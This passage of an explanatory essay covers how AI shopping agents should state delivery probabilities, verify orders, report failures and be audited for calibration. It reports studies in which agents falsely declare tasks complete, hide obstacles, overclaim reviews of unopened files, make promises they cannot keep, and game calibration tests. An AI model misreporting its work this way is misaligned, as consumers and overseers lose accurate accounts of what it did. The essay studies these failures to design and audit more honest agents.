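In a second experiment, the answers opened with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", regardless of the model's internal confidence. Steyvers and colleagues then looked only at the cases where the phrase matched that confidence. In those cases, people judged more accurately how likely the answers were to be correct, and were better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

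*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reviews work in which hedged wording made people less confident and less willing to accept an AI's advice, without making their decisions more accurate. A hedge may help only when it varies with the risk. If an agent attaches "delays may occur" to every order, the consumer can't tell which order is actually at risk.

People in Steyvers and colleagues' study couldn't answer the questions better themselves even when the AI's hedges matched its confidence, because they mostly lacked the knowledge to improve on a doubtful answer. *Referential Uncertainty* reports a similar result, in which people struggled with the same cases as the AI. A gift buyer is in a stronger position because they know whether Friday is essential and whether a card would do in the meantime, which the agent may not know. But unless the agent also offers a realistic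 alternative, telling the buyer the probability of a delay does little except worry them.

The agent's model shouldn't decide on its own how to word the uncertainty. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) notes that phrases such as "probably" and "I think" often fail to reflect a model's internal confidence. Among the studies reviewed in *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026), one found that models stated an average confidence of 94% however good their explanations were. Another found that models were less likely to explain probabilities when the situation was severe or the user sounded anxious. A consumer who writes that a birthday will be ruined without the gift could therefore be less likely to learn the probability of a problem. The operator can avoid this by having ordinary software insert the corrected probability into the message.

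### Facts that agents don't pass on

There is less research on agents that act. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, 2026), 20 students used the OpenClaw agent for five everyday tasks. They wanted the most control over actions that others would see and they couldn't undo. Sending an email worried them more than a higher-stakes task whose result they could check. They also regretted letting the agent act without a preview, even when they rated the result a success. An earlier experiment with 248 people, cited in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), included flight bookings and online payments. The quality of the agent's plan and the user's involvement in carrying it out affected how well users' trust matched the agent's performance.

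Both results favor a message before payment, but they concern trust in delegation more than the content of the message. *Thinking Is Not Telling* (Li, Oh and colleagues, 2026) directly studied what customer service agents in simulated shops and airlines told users before changing an order or a booking.

In one case, a customer wanted to cancel a garden hose that was part of a larger order, but the shop's system could cancel only the whole order. One agent explained this, and the customer decided to keep everything. Another agent, which had to write private notes before each step, noted the request and the details it needed to confirm. It then asked why the customer wanted to cancel, without mentioning the other items, and the customer approved the cancellation.

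More private reasoning didn't reliably fix such omissions. When Li, Oh and colleagues made five models write notes before every step, some results improved and others got worse. GPT-4.1's rate of completing a retail task twice in a row fell from 63% to 52%, while its rate on airline tasks rose from 31% to 41%.

The researchers then paired each of 214 failed conversations with a successful one on the same task. In each failed conversation, they rewrote the agent's last message before it first changed the order, adding facts that only the successful agent had told the user, and let the conversation continue. This corrected 12% of the first changes that had been wrong. Making the message longer without adding the missing facts corrected 6%.

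Whole tasks improved much less. With the added facts, 20% of the failed conversations succeeded, compared with 19% with padding, so some of these successes may come from giving the agent and the user a second try. For one model, DeepSeek-V3.1, more of the failed retail conversations succeeded with padding than with the facts. The missing facts evidently matter for the agent's next decision, but it can still make mistakes afterwards.

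The information most often missing from failed conversations was a correction of something the user had misunderstood or a rule that limited what the user could do. In a purchase, the missing fact might be that the blue gift has sold out or that the fare is non-refundable. Telling GPT-4o to disclose such facts before asking for a decision raised its success rate from 52% to 58% when it also had to write notes, and from 58% to 61% when it didn't. The same instruction raised DeepSeek-V3.1's success rate by three points with notes and by almost nothing without them.

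The study used simulated users and two models that are now old, so the size of these gains may differ with real users and newer models. None of the five kinds of information in the study was a probability, so an agent could pass on every rule and option correctly and still not tell the consumer that, for example, one order in four will arrive after Friday.

### Whether people read warnings

The obvious objection is that people ignore disclosures. Wintle and colleagues report that participants in an earlier study by Budescu's group opened the table explaining the probability phrases only one time in eight. In their own pilot, only 4 of 12 people noticed the pop-up with the numbers. A long message can be worse than an unread one, because length by itself made people trust AI answers more. A consumer who gets warnings about stock, weather, the carrier and the returns policy with every order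 may well approve all the orders without reading the warnings.

This is a good argument against long warnings and against putting important ones behind a link, but a much weaker one against a short sentence in the message itself, where numbers worked in Wintle and colleagues' experiment. The agent can mention only risks that might change what the consumer does, using the same reasoning as for deciding whether to ask a question.

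Suppose a shop on the consumer's way home has the same gift for $6 more and would raise the chance of having it by Friday from 74% to 94%. Switching is worthwhile if

loss from a late gift > $6 / (0.94 − 0.74) = $30

Some people would lose more than $30 from a late birthday present and others would lose less. The agent can't be sure which kind of person it is buying for, so it should report the risk. If the original seller offered a 92% chance of on-time delivery, the threshold would be $6 / 0.02 = $300. Hardly anyone would switch, so the agent could leave the comparison out.

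The operator could abuse the discretion this filter gives it. An operator that earns commission from the original seller has a reason to decide that the shop on the way home isn't relevant. The filter also fails if the agent underestimates how much a delay would harm the consumer. A consumer who mentions a deadline has shown that it matters, so for the gift the agent should always include the chance of arriving by Friday, even if that chance is high.

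### How precise the percentage should be

A figure such as 74% looks as if the agent could tell it apart from 73%. It usually can't. If the estimate comes from *n* comparable orders, of which a share *p* arrived on time, luck alone gives it a margin of error of about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

For an estimate near 75%, the margin of error is 19 percentage points with 20 past orders and 6 points with 200. The agent would need about 7,200 orders to reduce it to one point. The formula also applies only if the past orders resemble this one.

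For the gift, the four-step calculation gave 74%. The seller delivered 160 of 200 orders on time, and multiplying that rate by the agent's 95% chance of ordering correctly gives 76%. Neither method is clearly better, so the agent can't be more precise than "about 75%".

If the agent has data on a few hundred similar orders, rounding to the nearest 5% seems reasonable. If it has only a few dozen, it can say "roughly 3 in 4" or give a range, such as 60% to 90%. Budescu recommends something similar for climate reports. Each probability phrase would have a standard range, which authors could narrow only if the data justified it.

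Rounding needs more care near 0% and 100%. If the agent rounds 98% up to 100%, it promises an outcome that still has a small risk of failing. The agent can give exact figures for past orders, such as "160 of the last 200 orders arrived in time", because they describe what happened and don't imply a forecast accurate to the nearest percentage point.

### Three messages about the gift

Suppose the agent writes to the consumer on Monday, December 7, before paying. An overconfident agent might write:

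> I found the gift, and it will arrive on Thursday, December 17, a day before you need it. Shall I order it?

The agent has presented the seller's date as a fact. A consumer who reads this has no reason to look at another shop, and about one in four who approve such an order will not have the right gift by Friday. The extra day also sounds like a safety margin, although the 74% already includes it.

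A vague agent might write:

> I found the gift. It should probably arrive by Friday, but delays are possible at this busy time of year. Shall I order it?

This message would be just as true if the chance were 55% or 95%, so the consumer has to guess what "probably" means. Its warning about delays applies to every parcel in December. The message may also reduce trust in the agent more than a number would, if findings about vague statements of statistics also apply to deliveries.

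A calibrated agent might write:

> I haven't ordered the gift yet. It has about a 75% chance of reaching you by Friday, December 18. The main risk is that the seller ships it late, which happens with about 1 order in 10. I based this on 200 earlier orders from this seller to your area, and allowed for my own mistakes. The shop on your way home has the same gift for $6 more, and buying it there would raise the chance to about 95%. The shop can hold one for you until 6 p.m. today. Which would you prefer?

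The chance comes first and refers to the consumer's deadline, so the consumer doesn't have to work it out from a range of dates. Naming late dispatch as the main cause helps the consumer see why another seller would be safer and why faster shipping from the same seller might not help much. Mentioning the 200 orders shows that the figure has some evidence behind it, and lets a consumer who knows that this year's postal strike has changed things see that the record may be out of date.

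Without the alternative, the consumer would know that the order was risky but would have to start shopping again to do anything about it. The 6 p.m. limit matters because the safer choice may be gone by Tuesday.

This message is about three times as long as either of the others, which is a disadvantage on a phone. If the agent has to shorten the message, it can put the detail about the 200 orders behind a link and keep the 75%, the reason and the shop. If no other shop has the gift, the agent should offer another option, such as a different present that can arrive by Wednesday or a card to hand over on the day.

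## Confirming the order and reporting problems afterwards

Suppose the consumer accepts the 75% chance and tells the agent to buy the gift from the original seller. The agent pays and sees a thank-you page, but that page doesn't prove that the seller has the order. Before the agent reports success, it should open the order history on the seller's site, find the new order and compare it with the consumer's request.

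### Checking that the order exists

Agents often skip this check. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (Yin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) introduces BreakingWeb, a benchmark of 519 tasks on seven self-hosted websites that tests how agents handle website faults. Each agent did every task twice, once on the normal site and once with a planted fault, such as a slow page, a decoy or a server error. The instruction and the test for success stayed the same, and a competent user could notice each fault and work around it.

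The researchers checked the data the site had stored and ignored what the agent reported. For example, an agent that had to mark five invoice emails as read would fail if it marked only four, or all five and another message.

With the faults, the pass rates of the six main agents fell by 18 to 28 percentage points. In 75% of the failures that the researchers classified, the agent declared the run finished although a required change was missing. In another 18%, the agent made the required changes but also altered something it should have left alone, which in a shop could mean ordering the gift twice. In the remaining 7%, the agent got stuck.

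| Agent | Faulted runs it passed | Share that had failed among faulted runs it declared finished |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.5% | 54% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42.6% | 57% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.1% | 65% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.6% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 28.1% | 58% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15.2% | 85% |

The two Claude models declared only about 65% of their faulted runs finished, while the other four models declared almost all of theirs finished. Despite this caution, the Claude models' declarations were no more reliable than Gemini's.

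One of the most damaging faults was a false success message. When the agent submitted a form, the researchers' software intercepted the request and returned a success message, but the site's data didn't change. The six agents encountered this fault in 504 runs and failed 70% of them. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro had to return an item to a shop. It submitted the return, received the false message and declared the task finished at its fifth step without checking the order's status. It completed the same return on the normal site. A consumer who trusted its report would be waiting for a refund on a return the shop had never registered.

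People coped with the faults much better. On 140 of the tasks, their first-attempt pass rate fell from 76% to 66%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 72% to 45% on the full set. The main effect on people was extra work, with their median number of clicks and other browser events rising from 37 to 47. When people repeated a task straight away, the faults lowered their pass rate only from 81% to 75%, but that comparison is less fair because the agents never got a second try.

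These figures don't show how often agents are wrong about real orders, because Yin and colleagues planted a fault in every run and real shops rarely send false success messages. The models tested are also no longer the newest. But even without faults, the best agent failed 28% of the tasks, so its own report would have been a poor basis for confirming an order on a working site.

A site can also accept an order and store it wrongly. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) had six models complete a task on a simulated service, then changed one detail of the service without notice and set a similar task. In one case, they renamed a calendar's invitee field from "attendees" to "guests". The agent could see the new name but reused the old one. The calendar accepted the request but ignored the unknown field, so it saved an event with nobody invited. The agent reported that it had scheduled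 the event.

When the service had complete documentation, the agents reported the task as done in 347 of the 348 runs that failed after such a change. When the documentation left out what the values meant, they did so in 92% of the failed runs. With complete documentation, agents that had never used the service succeeded in 88–100% of tasks, while agents whose experience was out of date succeeded in 26–49%. A buying agent's good record at a familiar shop therefore doesn't justify skipping the check.

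When agents used the old form and then checked what the service had saved, they ended with the error corrected in 94 of 97 runs. Instructing agents to check the saved result raised success from 46% to 91% with complete documentation, and from 23% to 69% with incomplete documentation. The instruction added four to eight model calls, which more than doubled the total because these tasks normally needed only about three. The same number of extra calls would add perhaps 6–12% to a purchase that takes 64 browser calls, the median for Sonnet 4.6's successful runs in ClawBench.

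An agent may fail to correct an error even when it is shown the stored record. When the service returned the record automatically after every change, success rose from 45% to 79%, but in 59 of the 77 remaining failures, the record showed the error and the agent did nothing about it. An operator should therefore have ordinary software compare the order record with the request, field by field.

Xu and colleagues used small simulated services and a very simple agent program, so the gain could differ in a shop, but the method carries over easily. The agent loads the order history as a new page, because rereading the thank-you page only repeats the message in doubt. The software then compares the item, color, quantity, price, address and shipping speed. This comparison would have caught the pink tumbler while Jordan could still try to cancel it. The agent's own confidence can't replace the record,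 because that confidence tends to be far too high.

If the order isn't in the history, it may have gone through but not appeared yet. The agent should look again after a few minutes and search the consumer's email for a confirmation. It shouldn't press the payment button again in the meantime, or the consumer may end up with two gifts.

### Reporting failures the agent can see

In the runs above, the agents mostly didn't detect that anything had gone wrong. But an agent can also receive an error message and still report success. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested this separately from the agent's other skills by having six models write only the reply to the user. Each of the 100 requests came with a record of a tool failure, such as a web page that hadn't loaded or a missing attachment. Each model answered every request twice under each of three sets of instructions,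 and people labeled all 3,600 replies.

| Instructions to the model | False success reports | Replies with invented details | Useful replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be accurate and helpful | 22.8% | 28.3% | 74.9% |
| Also make no unsupported claims, and disclose the problem | 9.3% | 14.3% | 89.2% |
| Fill in four fields: status, evidence, limitation, next action | 0.8% | 0.8% | 98.8% |

The replies became more useful as they became more honest, presumably because asking a user to upload a missing attachment again helps them more than inventing a summary of it.

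The general instruction to be transparent helped some models much more than others. It cut Claude Sonnet 5's false success reports from 34% to 3%, but Nemotron Super 3's only from 26.5% to 20.5%. With the four fields, no model's rate exceeded 2%, which is reason enough for an operator that changes models often to prefer them.

The 22.8% rate depends heavily on how users asked. In the first three models tested, the rate of false success reports was close to zero when the user asked neutrally, was in a hurry or expected a particular answer, but it reached 85% when the request forced a choice of answers. These models' overall rate was 28.5% across five equally common kinds of request, so the fifth kind, requests to conceal the failure, must have produced nearly all the remaining false reports, at a rate of up to 57%.

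Consumers will unintentionally demand answers that agents have no evidence for. For example, someone might write "just tell me yes or no, did you order it?" while the payment page is frozen. The agent can't tell whether the order went through, so the status field needs to allow "unknown".

The requests in this experiment were invented, and most involved a single step. Every one contained a failure, so the results can't show whether the four fields would lead an agent to report "unknown" for orders that went through. That mistake could lead a consumer to buy the gift again elsewhere. An operator can test for it by running the same form on orders it knows the seller has accepted. Zhu and colleagues also changed the wording, the rules and the format together, so it's unclear which of them helped. They don't report having a second person label the same replies.

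An agent can't use the fields to report a failure it hasn't noticed. In the return case, Gemini could have entered the false success message as its evidence. The operator has to define what evidence each status requires. "Ordered" should require an order in the seller's records, and "shipped" should require a scan by the carrier.

An agent can also mislead the consumer by not mentioning an obstacle. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that in two alignment tests, these models failed to mention obstacles, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. They scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of the other tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on this problem, called "Blocker Deception".

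OpenAI found that adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. A shopping agent built on the same models may not have those instructions, so its operator should write some and test them on obstacles that matter in shopping. A delivery slot that disappears during checkout would be a good test, because the agent can pick a later slot and complete the order without mentioning the change.

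### Reports that overstate the work

Sometimes an agent does less than it reports even though no tool has failed. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to review sets of files, for example to audit a billing service's code. They compared each agent's report with the files it had opened, counting a file as opened if the agent had read even one line unique to it.

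The agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs, although all the files would have fit in each model's context. The prompts asked the agents to explain how they had scoped the review. Yet when the review was incomplete, 80.4% of the reports were misleading, with about 53% claiming that it was complete and about 27% not mentioning that it was incomplete. The misleading share ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna.

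These prompts put no pressure on the agents, yet the agents behaved differently from those in Zhu and colleagues' study, which found almost no false reports without pressure. This is probably because a failed tool leaves an error message for the agent to see, while an unopened file leaves no sign that it exists.

The false claims often hid real problems. Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of them, while agents that had opened every file missed 32%. When agents were required to share the work with helper agents, more reviews covered every file, but 83–100% of the incomplete reviews were still misleading, depending on the model. An operator that splits a search among several shopping agents shouldn't expect the final report to be more honest.

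The researchers designed these file reviews to be demanding, so the rates may be lower when a shopping agent compares a few sellers. The same kind of claim would still harm consumers. If an agent opens five of 12 listings and then reports that no other seller can deliver by Friday, the consumer may accept a 75% chance of on-time delivery without knowing that an unopened listing offered 95%. Ordinary software can count the listings the agent opened and add the number to the message, for example "I checked 5 of 12 sellers."

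Users complain about misreported actions too. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) searched 163,487 Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026 and found 6,623 reports of agents not carrying out a task as the user expected. In 679 of them (10.3%), the agent had misreported what it did, making this the fourth most common of 23 kinds of failure. One user found that an agent had left one of 15 files unchanged, although it had reported changing it.

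That 10.3% is a share of complaints, so it doesn't show how often agents misreport. Most of the complaints probably concern coding, since the largest communities were about coding. In a follow-up survey, 73 experienced users generally expected the kinds of failure they rated most serious to be the hardest to notice. They considered false reports of completed work both serious and hard to notice.

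Programmers can compare the files before and after the agent's changes, and one participant routinely reviewed every change rather than trusting the agent's summary. A shopper has no such comparison unless the agent provides one. Mittal and colleagues suggest showing users evidence from the system itself, such as screenshots or a short replay. For a purchase, a link to the order in the consumer's own account would be better than a screenshot of the thank-you page, because the screenshot would look just as convincing if the order didn't exist.

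### Promises to watch the order

A confirmation often ends with a promise such as "I'll let you know if anything changes." Many agents can't keep that promise because they only run when the user writes to them. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 293 requests for later action, such as a reminder to pay the rent or a message when a software build finishes. A reply failed if it promised something the agent had no means of doing, or claimed to have set a reminder that didn't exist. It also failed if the agent promised a reminder but didn't use the scheduling tool it had.

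Four small open models with no tools failed in 45.9% of their replies. Most of these failures were empty promises, but in 8.7% of all replies the models claimed an action that had never happened. GPT-6.1 Sol failed in only 4.4% and never made such a claim, although it also judged its own replies. Replies failed 82% of the time when the request was to remember something for next time, and 19% of the time when it was to watch for an event, which is the request closest to tracking a parcel.

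The judge was somewhat too strict, marking some replies as failures that human labelers accepted. Even if every such disagreement counts in the models' favor, the small models' failure rate is at least 31.5%.

Tang and colleagues tried three fixes on the small models. The table gives the change in percentage points:

| Fix | Failures, no tools | Failures, with a scheduler | Wrongly refused requests, with a scheduler |
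|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the model when it runs and what it can do later | −20.9 | −0.1 | +1.9 |
| Tell the model to use the right tool or decline | −40.6 | −4.4 | +8.8 |
| Check each reply and rewrite it if it fails | −42.5 | −12.5 | +0.8 |

Rewriting gave the best results, but it only removes the promise. The consumer gets an honest message, but still nobody is tracking the parcel. None of the three fixes reliably made a model use its scheduler.

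The operator of a buying agent can avoid the problem by having ordinary software, rather than the model, schedule checks on dispatch and delivery as soon as the order appears in the seller's record. The model may promise an update only if a check is scheduled, and the message should give the day of the check so that the consumer can tell if it is missed.

### The gift order after purchase

The agent places the order on Monday, December 7, and finds it in the seller's record. It can now send a confirmation:

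> Status: The seller has your order for the gift.
>
> Evidence: The order is in your account on the seller's site (link). The item, color, address and shipping speed match your request.
>
> Limitation: The seller hasn't shipped the gift yet. It has about an 80% chance of reaching you by Friday, December 18.
>
> Next action: You don't need to do anything. I'll check on Wednesday evening whether the carrier has the parcel, and write to you if it doesn't.

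The chance has risen from 75% to 80% because the agent has ruled out a mistake of its own. The limitation field is a good place for the forecast because it separates what the agent has confirmed from what it still expects.

The listing promised dispatch within two days, but on Wednesday evening the carrier has no record of the parcel. The operator's 200 past orders from this seller show how serious that is. Suppose that 170 of them left on time and 156 of those arrived within 11 days. Of the 30 that didn't leave on time, only 4 arrived within 11 days. The chance of having the gift by Friday has therefore fallen from 160 in 200, or 80%, to 4 in 30, or 13%:

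> The seller promised to ship your gift by today, but it doesn't seem to have left. At 8 p.m. the carrier had no record of the parcel, and the seller's order page still showed it as "processing." I don't know the reason or the new shipping date. The chance that the gift reaches you by Friday, December 18, has fallen from about 80% to roughly 15%. Only 4 of 30 earlier orders that this seller shipped late arrived in time. The shop on your way home still has the gift for $6 more, and buying it there gives you about a 95% chance of having it by Friday. Shall I ask the seller to cancel, and buy it from the shop once the seller agrees?

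If the seller has sent a legal delay notice, the agent should include it here, because the consumer's silence may count as consent. The agent should also keep the last two steps in order, because buying the second gift first might leave the consumer paying for both.

The consumer decides to wait, and on Friday, December 11, the seller cancels:

> The seller has cancelled your order, so this gift won't arrive. They emailed at 9:10 this morning to say it's out of stock, and the order page shows the cancellation. I can't see a refund on your card yet, but the seller has until December 22 to send it. The shop on your way home has two left, at $6 more than you paid. Shall I buy one for you to collect today?

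This message gives no probability for the original order because its outcome is already known. Saying "there may be a problem with your order" would be harmful, since the consumer might wait for the parcel instead of using the remaining week to replace it. The agent also asks before buying the replacement, because the consumer approved only the first purchase.

### When a change is worth a message

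Whatever the probability, the agent should message the consumer about events such as a cancellation, a substitution, a delay notice or a question from the seller, because the consumer may lose money or a right by not responding.

As with risks before the purchase, a change in the forecast deserves one if it could change what the consumer does. Rearranging the earlier comparison of the two shops gives a threshold for *p*, the current order's chance of arriving in time. If the best alternative has a chance *q*, switching costs *k* and missing Friday would cost *L*, the consumer should switch when

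p < q − k / L

Suppose missing Friday would cost this consumer $25. Switching now means paying $6 more, reading a message and cancelling an order. If the consumer would pay $2 to avoid the reading and cancelling, the threshold is 0.94 − (6 + 2)/25 = 62%.

The agent should therefore send a message when the chance of on-time delivery drops below about 60%. It can leave a fall from 80% to 70% for the next scheduled message, but it should report the missed dispatch right away. If missing the deadline would cost $400, the threshold would be 92%, and the agent should immediately report even a slip from 95% to 90%.

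The agent should also message the consumer when the chance of on-time delivery rises back above the threshold. A consumer who was told "roughly 15%" may be about to buy another gift when the carrier finally scans the parcel and the chance recovers to 70%. Other good news, such as a rise from 80% to 92% after an on-time dispatch, can go on the order page without a message.

Often the agent won't know how much a late gift would matter, or whether there is an alternative. A simple default is to message the consumer when the chance of on-time delivery has fallen by 15 percentage points or more. That threshold is a judgment, but random noise would seldom trigger a message, because an estimate based on 200 orders has a margin of error of about 6 points. The agent has to measure the fall from the last figure it gave the consumer. If it compares each day's estimate with the previous day's, the chance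 could slide from 80% to 40% in steps of five points without triggering a message.

The timing of the checks matters as much as the threshold. If the consumer can last visit the shop on Thursday evening, the agent should update its forecast on Thursday morning, even if it has no new tracking data. If the parcel hasn't reached the local depot by then, its chance of arriving on Friday is lower than it was on Tuesday. A warning on Friday morning would leave the consumer time to do little more than buy a card.

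Based on this seller's record, an agent that checks on the promised dispatch day would send warnings for 30 of the 200 orders. Of those, 26 would miss the deadline, so only four warnings would be false alarms. Each warning would come nine days before the deadline, early enough to buy the gift elsewhere. But 40 of the 200 orders miss the deadline, and the seller dispatches the other 14 on time. To warn the consumer about those, the agent has to keep checking the carrier's tracking after dispatch.

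## Checking whether the stated probabilities were right

The agent gave the gift a 75% chance of arriving by Friday, but the seller cancelled the order. One failure doesn't show that 75% was wrong, but an audit of a few hundred orders can show whether the agent's forecasts are generally too high or too low. An operator can audit its own records, and a regulator could ask for them. A consumer group could place test orders through several agents and compare the forecasts with what arrives.

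### Recording forecasts and outcomes

The auditor needs every forecast exactly as the agent gave it before the consumer paid, along with the deadline, seller, region, shipping speed and model version. The auditor should score later updates separately, because almost any agent can give a 98% chance of on-time arrival once the parcel is on the delivery truck. The auditor should copy the log every night so that the operator can't edit a forecast after learning the outcome.

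The auditor has to define success before seeing any results, because the definition can change the conclusion. Suppose an agent gives each of 200 orders a 90% chance of success. Of these, 164 arrive on time as ordered, and another 12 arrive on time with a substitute. The success rate is 82% if substitutes count as failures, which makes the agent look overconfident, but 88% if they count as successes, which is close enough to 90% for luck to explain the difference. The fairest definition is whatever the agent told the consumer. If it gave a 90% chance of "the blue one by Friday" and a green one came, the order counts as a failure, even if the consumer kept it.

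Deadlines need a time zone. A seller replying to Amazon's 2024 notice *New updates to our on-time delivery policy and shipping settings* complained that a parcel delivered on July 5 had counted as late. Amazon's report gave the deadline as 6:59 a.m. Greenwich Mean Time on July 5, which was still July 4 in California.

Wrong outcome records can make a good agent look overconfident. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on two benchmarks, including one that simulates customer service. They excluded 24 of that benchmark's 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in them, such as wrong answer keys. Without those tasks, the agents' calibration generally looked better, because they were no longer penalized for being confident when they were right.

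### How many orders an audit needs

With substitutes counted as failures, the 200 orders fell 8 points short of the stated 90%. To judge whether luck could explain this, the auditor divides the gap by the standard error, which is about half the margin of error used for rounding percentages. With the stated probability as *p*, it is √(p(1 − p) / n):

| Orders given 90% | Arrived on time | Gap | Standard error | Gap in standard errors |
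|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 164 (82%) | 8 points | 2.1 points | 3.8 |
| 20 | 16 (80%) | 10 points | 6.7 points | 1.5 |

A calibrated agent would get a result as bad as the first row's in fewer than one in a thousand audits, and one as bad as the second row's in about 13% of audits. The second row is therefore much weaker evidence of miscalibration, even though its gap is larger.

If an agent states a 90% chance of success for each order but the true rate is 80%, an auditor needs about 85 orders to have an 80% chance of detecting the overconfidence, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The audit needs about 315 orders if the true rate is 85%, and about 1,850 if it is 88%. At $20 per order, a consumer group could detect a five-percentage-point gap for about $6,300 per agent, before any refunds.

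These figures are for a single stated probability. Measuring expected calibration error (ECE) across a range of forecasts takes more data. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) finds that reliably detecting an error of 2% takes over 10,000 samples, and that with fewer than 500 samples only errors above 10% are reliably detectable. An ECE above zero doesn't by itself show that an agent is miscalibrated, because small samples vary by chance. In groups of 20 orders given a 90% probability, even a perfectly calibrated agent's observed rate would differ from 90% by about five percentage points on average.

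The calculations also assume that orders succeed or fail independently, which is untrue if one snowstorm delays 30 parcels. Suppose the 200 orders came in weekly batches of 20, and outcomes within a week had a correlation of 0.1. The standard error would be √(1 + 19 × 0.1) = 1.7 times as large, so the gap would be 2.2 standard errors instead of 3.8. An audit should therefore spread its orders over many weeks.

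### Scoring delivery windows

An agent that always promises delivery within a month, with a 99% chance, may be perfectly calibrated and useless to anyone with a Friday deadline. The auditor needs a score that also penalizes vague forecasts. One is the interval score, which *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)Calibration* (2025) credits to Gneiting and Raftery (2007). For a window from day *l* to day *u* that should contain the arrival day *y* with probability 1 − α, with equal chances of missing on either side, the score is

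S = (u − l) + (2/α) × max(l − y, 0) + (2/α) × max(y − u, 0)

The first term is the width of the window, and the others penalize early and late arrivals outside it. Lower scores are better. For an 80% window, α is 0.2, so each day outside the window adds 10 points:

| 80% window for the gift | Score if it arrives December 16 | Score if it arrives December 19 |
|---|---|---|
| December 15 to 17 | 2 | 2 + 10 × 2 = 22 |
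| December 10 to 22 | 12 | 12 |
| December 7 to January 6 | 30 | 30 |

The narrow window scores badly on the late parcel, but a fair comparison needs many orders. If 20% of parcels miss the narrow window by two days each, its average score is 2 + 10 × 0.4 = 6, half that of the 12-day window. If 40% miss it by three days each, its average score is 14, and the wider window is better. Like the Brier score, this score is proper, so an agent gets its best expected score by reporting the window it actually believes.

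*Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (2020) reports that researchers have used the interval score for forecasts of Ebola and COVID-19. Deliveries raise extra problems. A lost parcel has no arrival day, so the auditor has to report lost parcels separately or assign them a fixed late date. Custom furniture is harder to predict than groceries, so two agents' scores are comparable only on similar orders. The score also penalizes a parcel that comes a day early as much as one that comes a day late, which makes little sense for a birthday present. For orders with a deadline, it is more useful to calculate the Brier score for a stated probability, such as the chance that the order arrives by Friday.

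### Passing a calibration test dishonestly

A forecaster can be calibrated without knowing anything about the subject. *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (2019) describes how Foster and Vohra showed that a charlatan with no knowledge of the weather can always produce calibrated forecasts. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (2024) notes that a forecaster can lower its expected calibration error (ECE) by basing predictions on past outcomes instead of its honest beliefs.

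A forecaster can make a bad record look accurate by adding deliberate errors. Suppose an agent gave 100 orders a 90% chance of arriving on time and only 80 did. If it then gives 90% to 100 orders that are practically certain to arrive on time, its record will be 180 successes out of 200, exactly 90%, although its forecasts were off by 10 points for both groups. *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (2025) explains that an auditor can remove this incentive by scoring a random sample of the forecasts. The Brier score also discourages the trick, because the false forecasts for the second 100 orders score 0.01, while honest ones would have scored a perfect 0.

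Hiding risky sellers among safe ones is more worrying for consumers. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (2024) analyzes an expert who knows the true odds, has her own interests and must pass a calibration test. Honest forecasts pass, but other strategies may also pass and serve her interests better. Suppose an operator earns commission from two sellers, one that delivers on time 95% of the time and another 65% of the time. If the sellers get equal numbers of orders and the agent gives every order an 80% chance of arriving on time, its forecasts are calibrated overall. But a consumer who would accept an 80% chance and refuse a 65% one now buys from both sellers.

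The Brier score would be 0.16 with the blended forecast and 0.14 with honest forecasts. An auditor could easily overlook that difference without an honest agent for comparison, but would find a 15-point error for both sellers by checking each one separately.

### Errors that an average hides

The stated probabilities are worth checking for other groups besides sellers, such as rush orders. Suppose an agent gives each of 1,000 orders a 90% chance of arriving on time, and 900 do. The overall rate matches the stated probability. But if 760 of the 800 ordinary orders were on time and only 140 of the 200 rush orders (70%) were, the agent was 20 points overconfident about rush orders, whose buyers probably care most about the date.

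Calibration within many overlapping groups is called multicalibration. An order can belong to several groups at once, such as rush orders, rural addresses and new sellers. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) uses a fixed list of interpretable groups and reports the expected calibration error (ECE) for the worst group as well as for all the data. The worst-group figure matters because a small group barely affects the overall ECE. If rush orders were 2% of all orders, a 20-point error in them would add only 0.4 points.

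Small groups also produce false alarms. *Towards unraveling calibration biases in medical image analysis* (2023) compared a set of images of light-skinned patients with a smaller random sample of those images. Most calibration measures differed significantly between the two, though only the sample size had changed. An auditor should therefore compare groups of equal size or give each gap with its standard error. Someone who tests 50 groups at the usual 5% level should expect two or three to fail by chance. Requiring a gap of about 3.3 standard errors prevents most such false alarms, and the 8-point gap above would still exceed that threshold if the orders were independent.

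Operators with enough data can correct these errors as well as find them. *MCGrad* (2025) describes a method that Meta has used on hundreds of its models. In live tests, the method significantly outperformed Platt scaling, a standard correction that ignores groups, on 24 of 27 models. But Meta's models make over a million such predictions per second, while a new shopping service may have only a few dozen rush orders to learn from.

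### Outcomes missing from the record

When a warning leads a consumer to shop elsewhere, the auditor can't see whether the order would have succeeded. If an agent gives 100 planned orders a 60% chance of success and 90 of the consumers shop elsewhere, the auditor has only 10 outcomes, and the success rate estimated from them has a standard error of about 15 percentage points. Those 10 consumers may also know something the agent doesn't, such as that the seller is around the corner, so their orders may not be representative of the other 90. The auditor could therefore miss an agent that warns people far too often. To get more outcomes, the auditor can place test orders with the sellers the agent warned about or check those sellers' deliveries to other customers.

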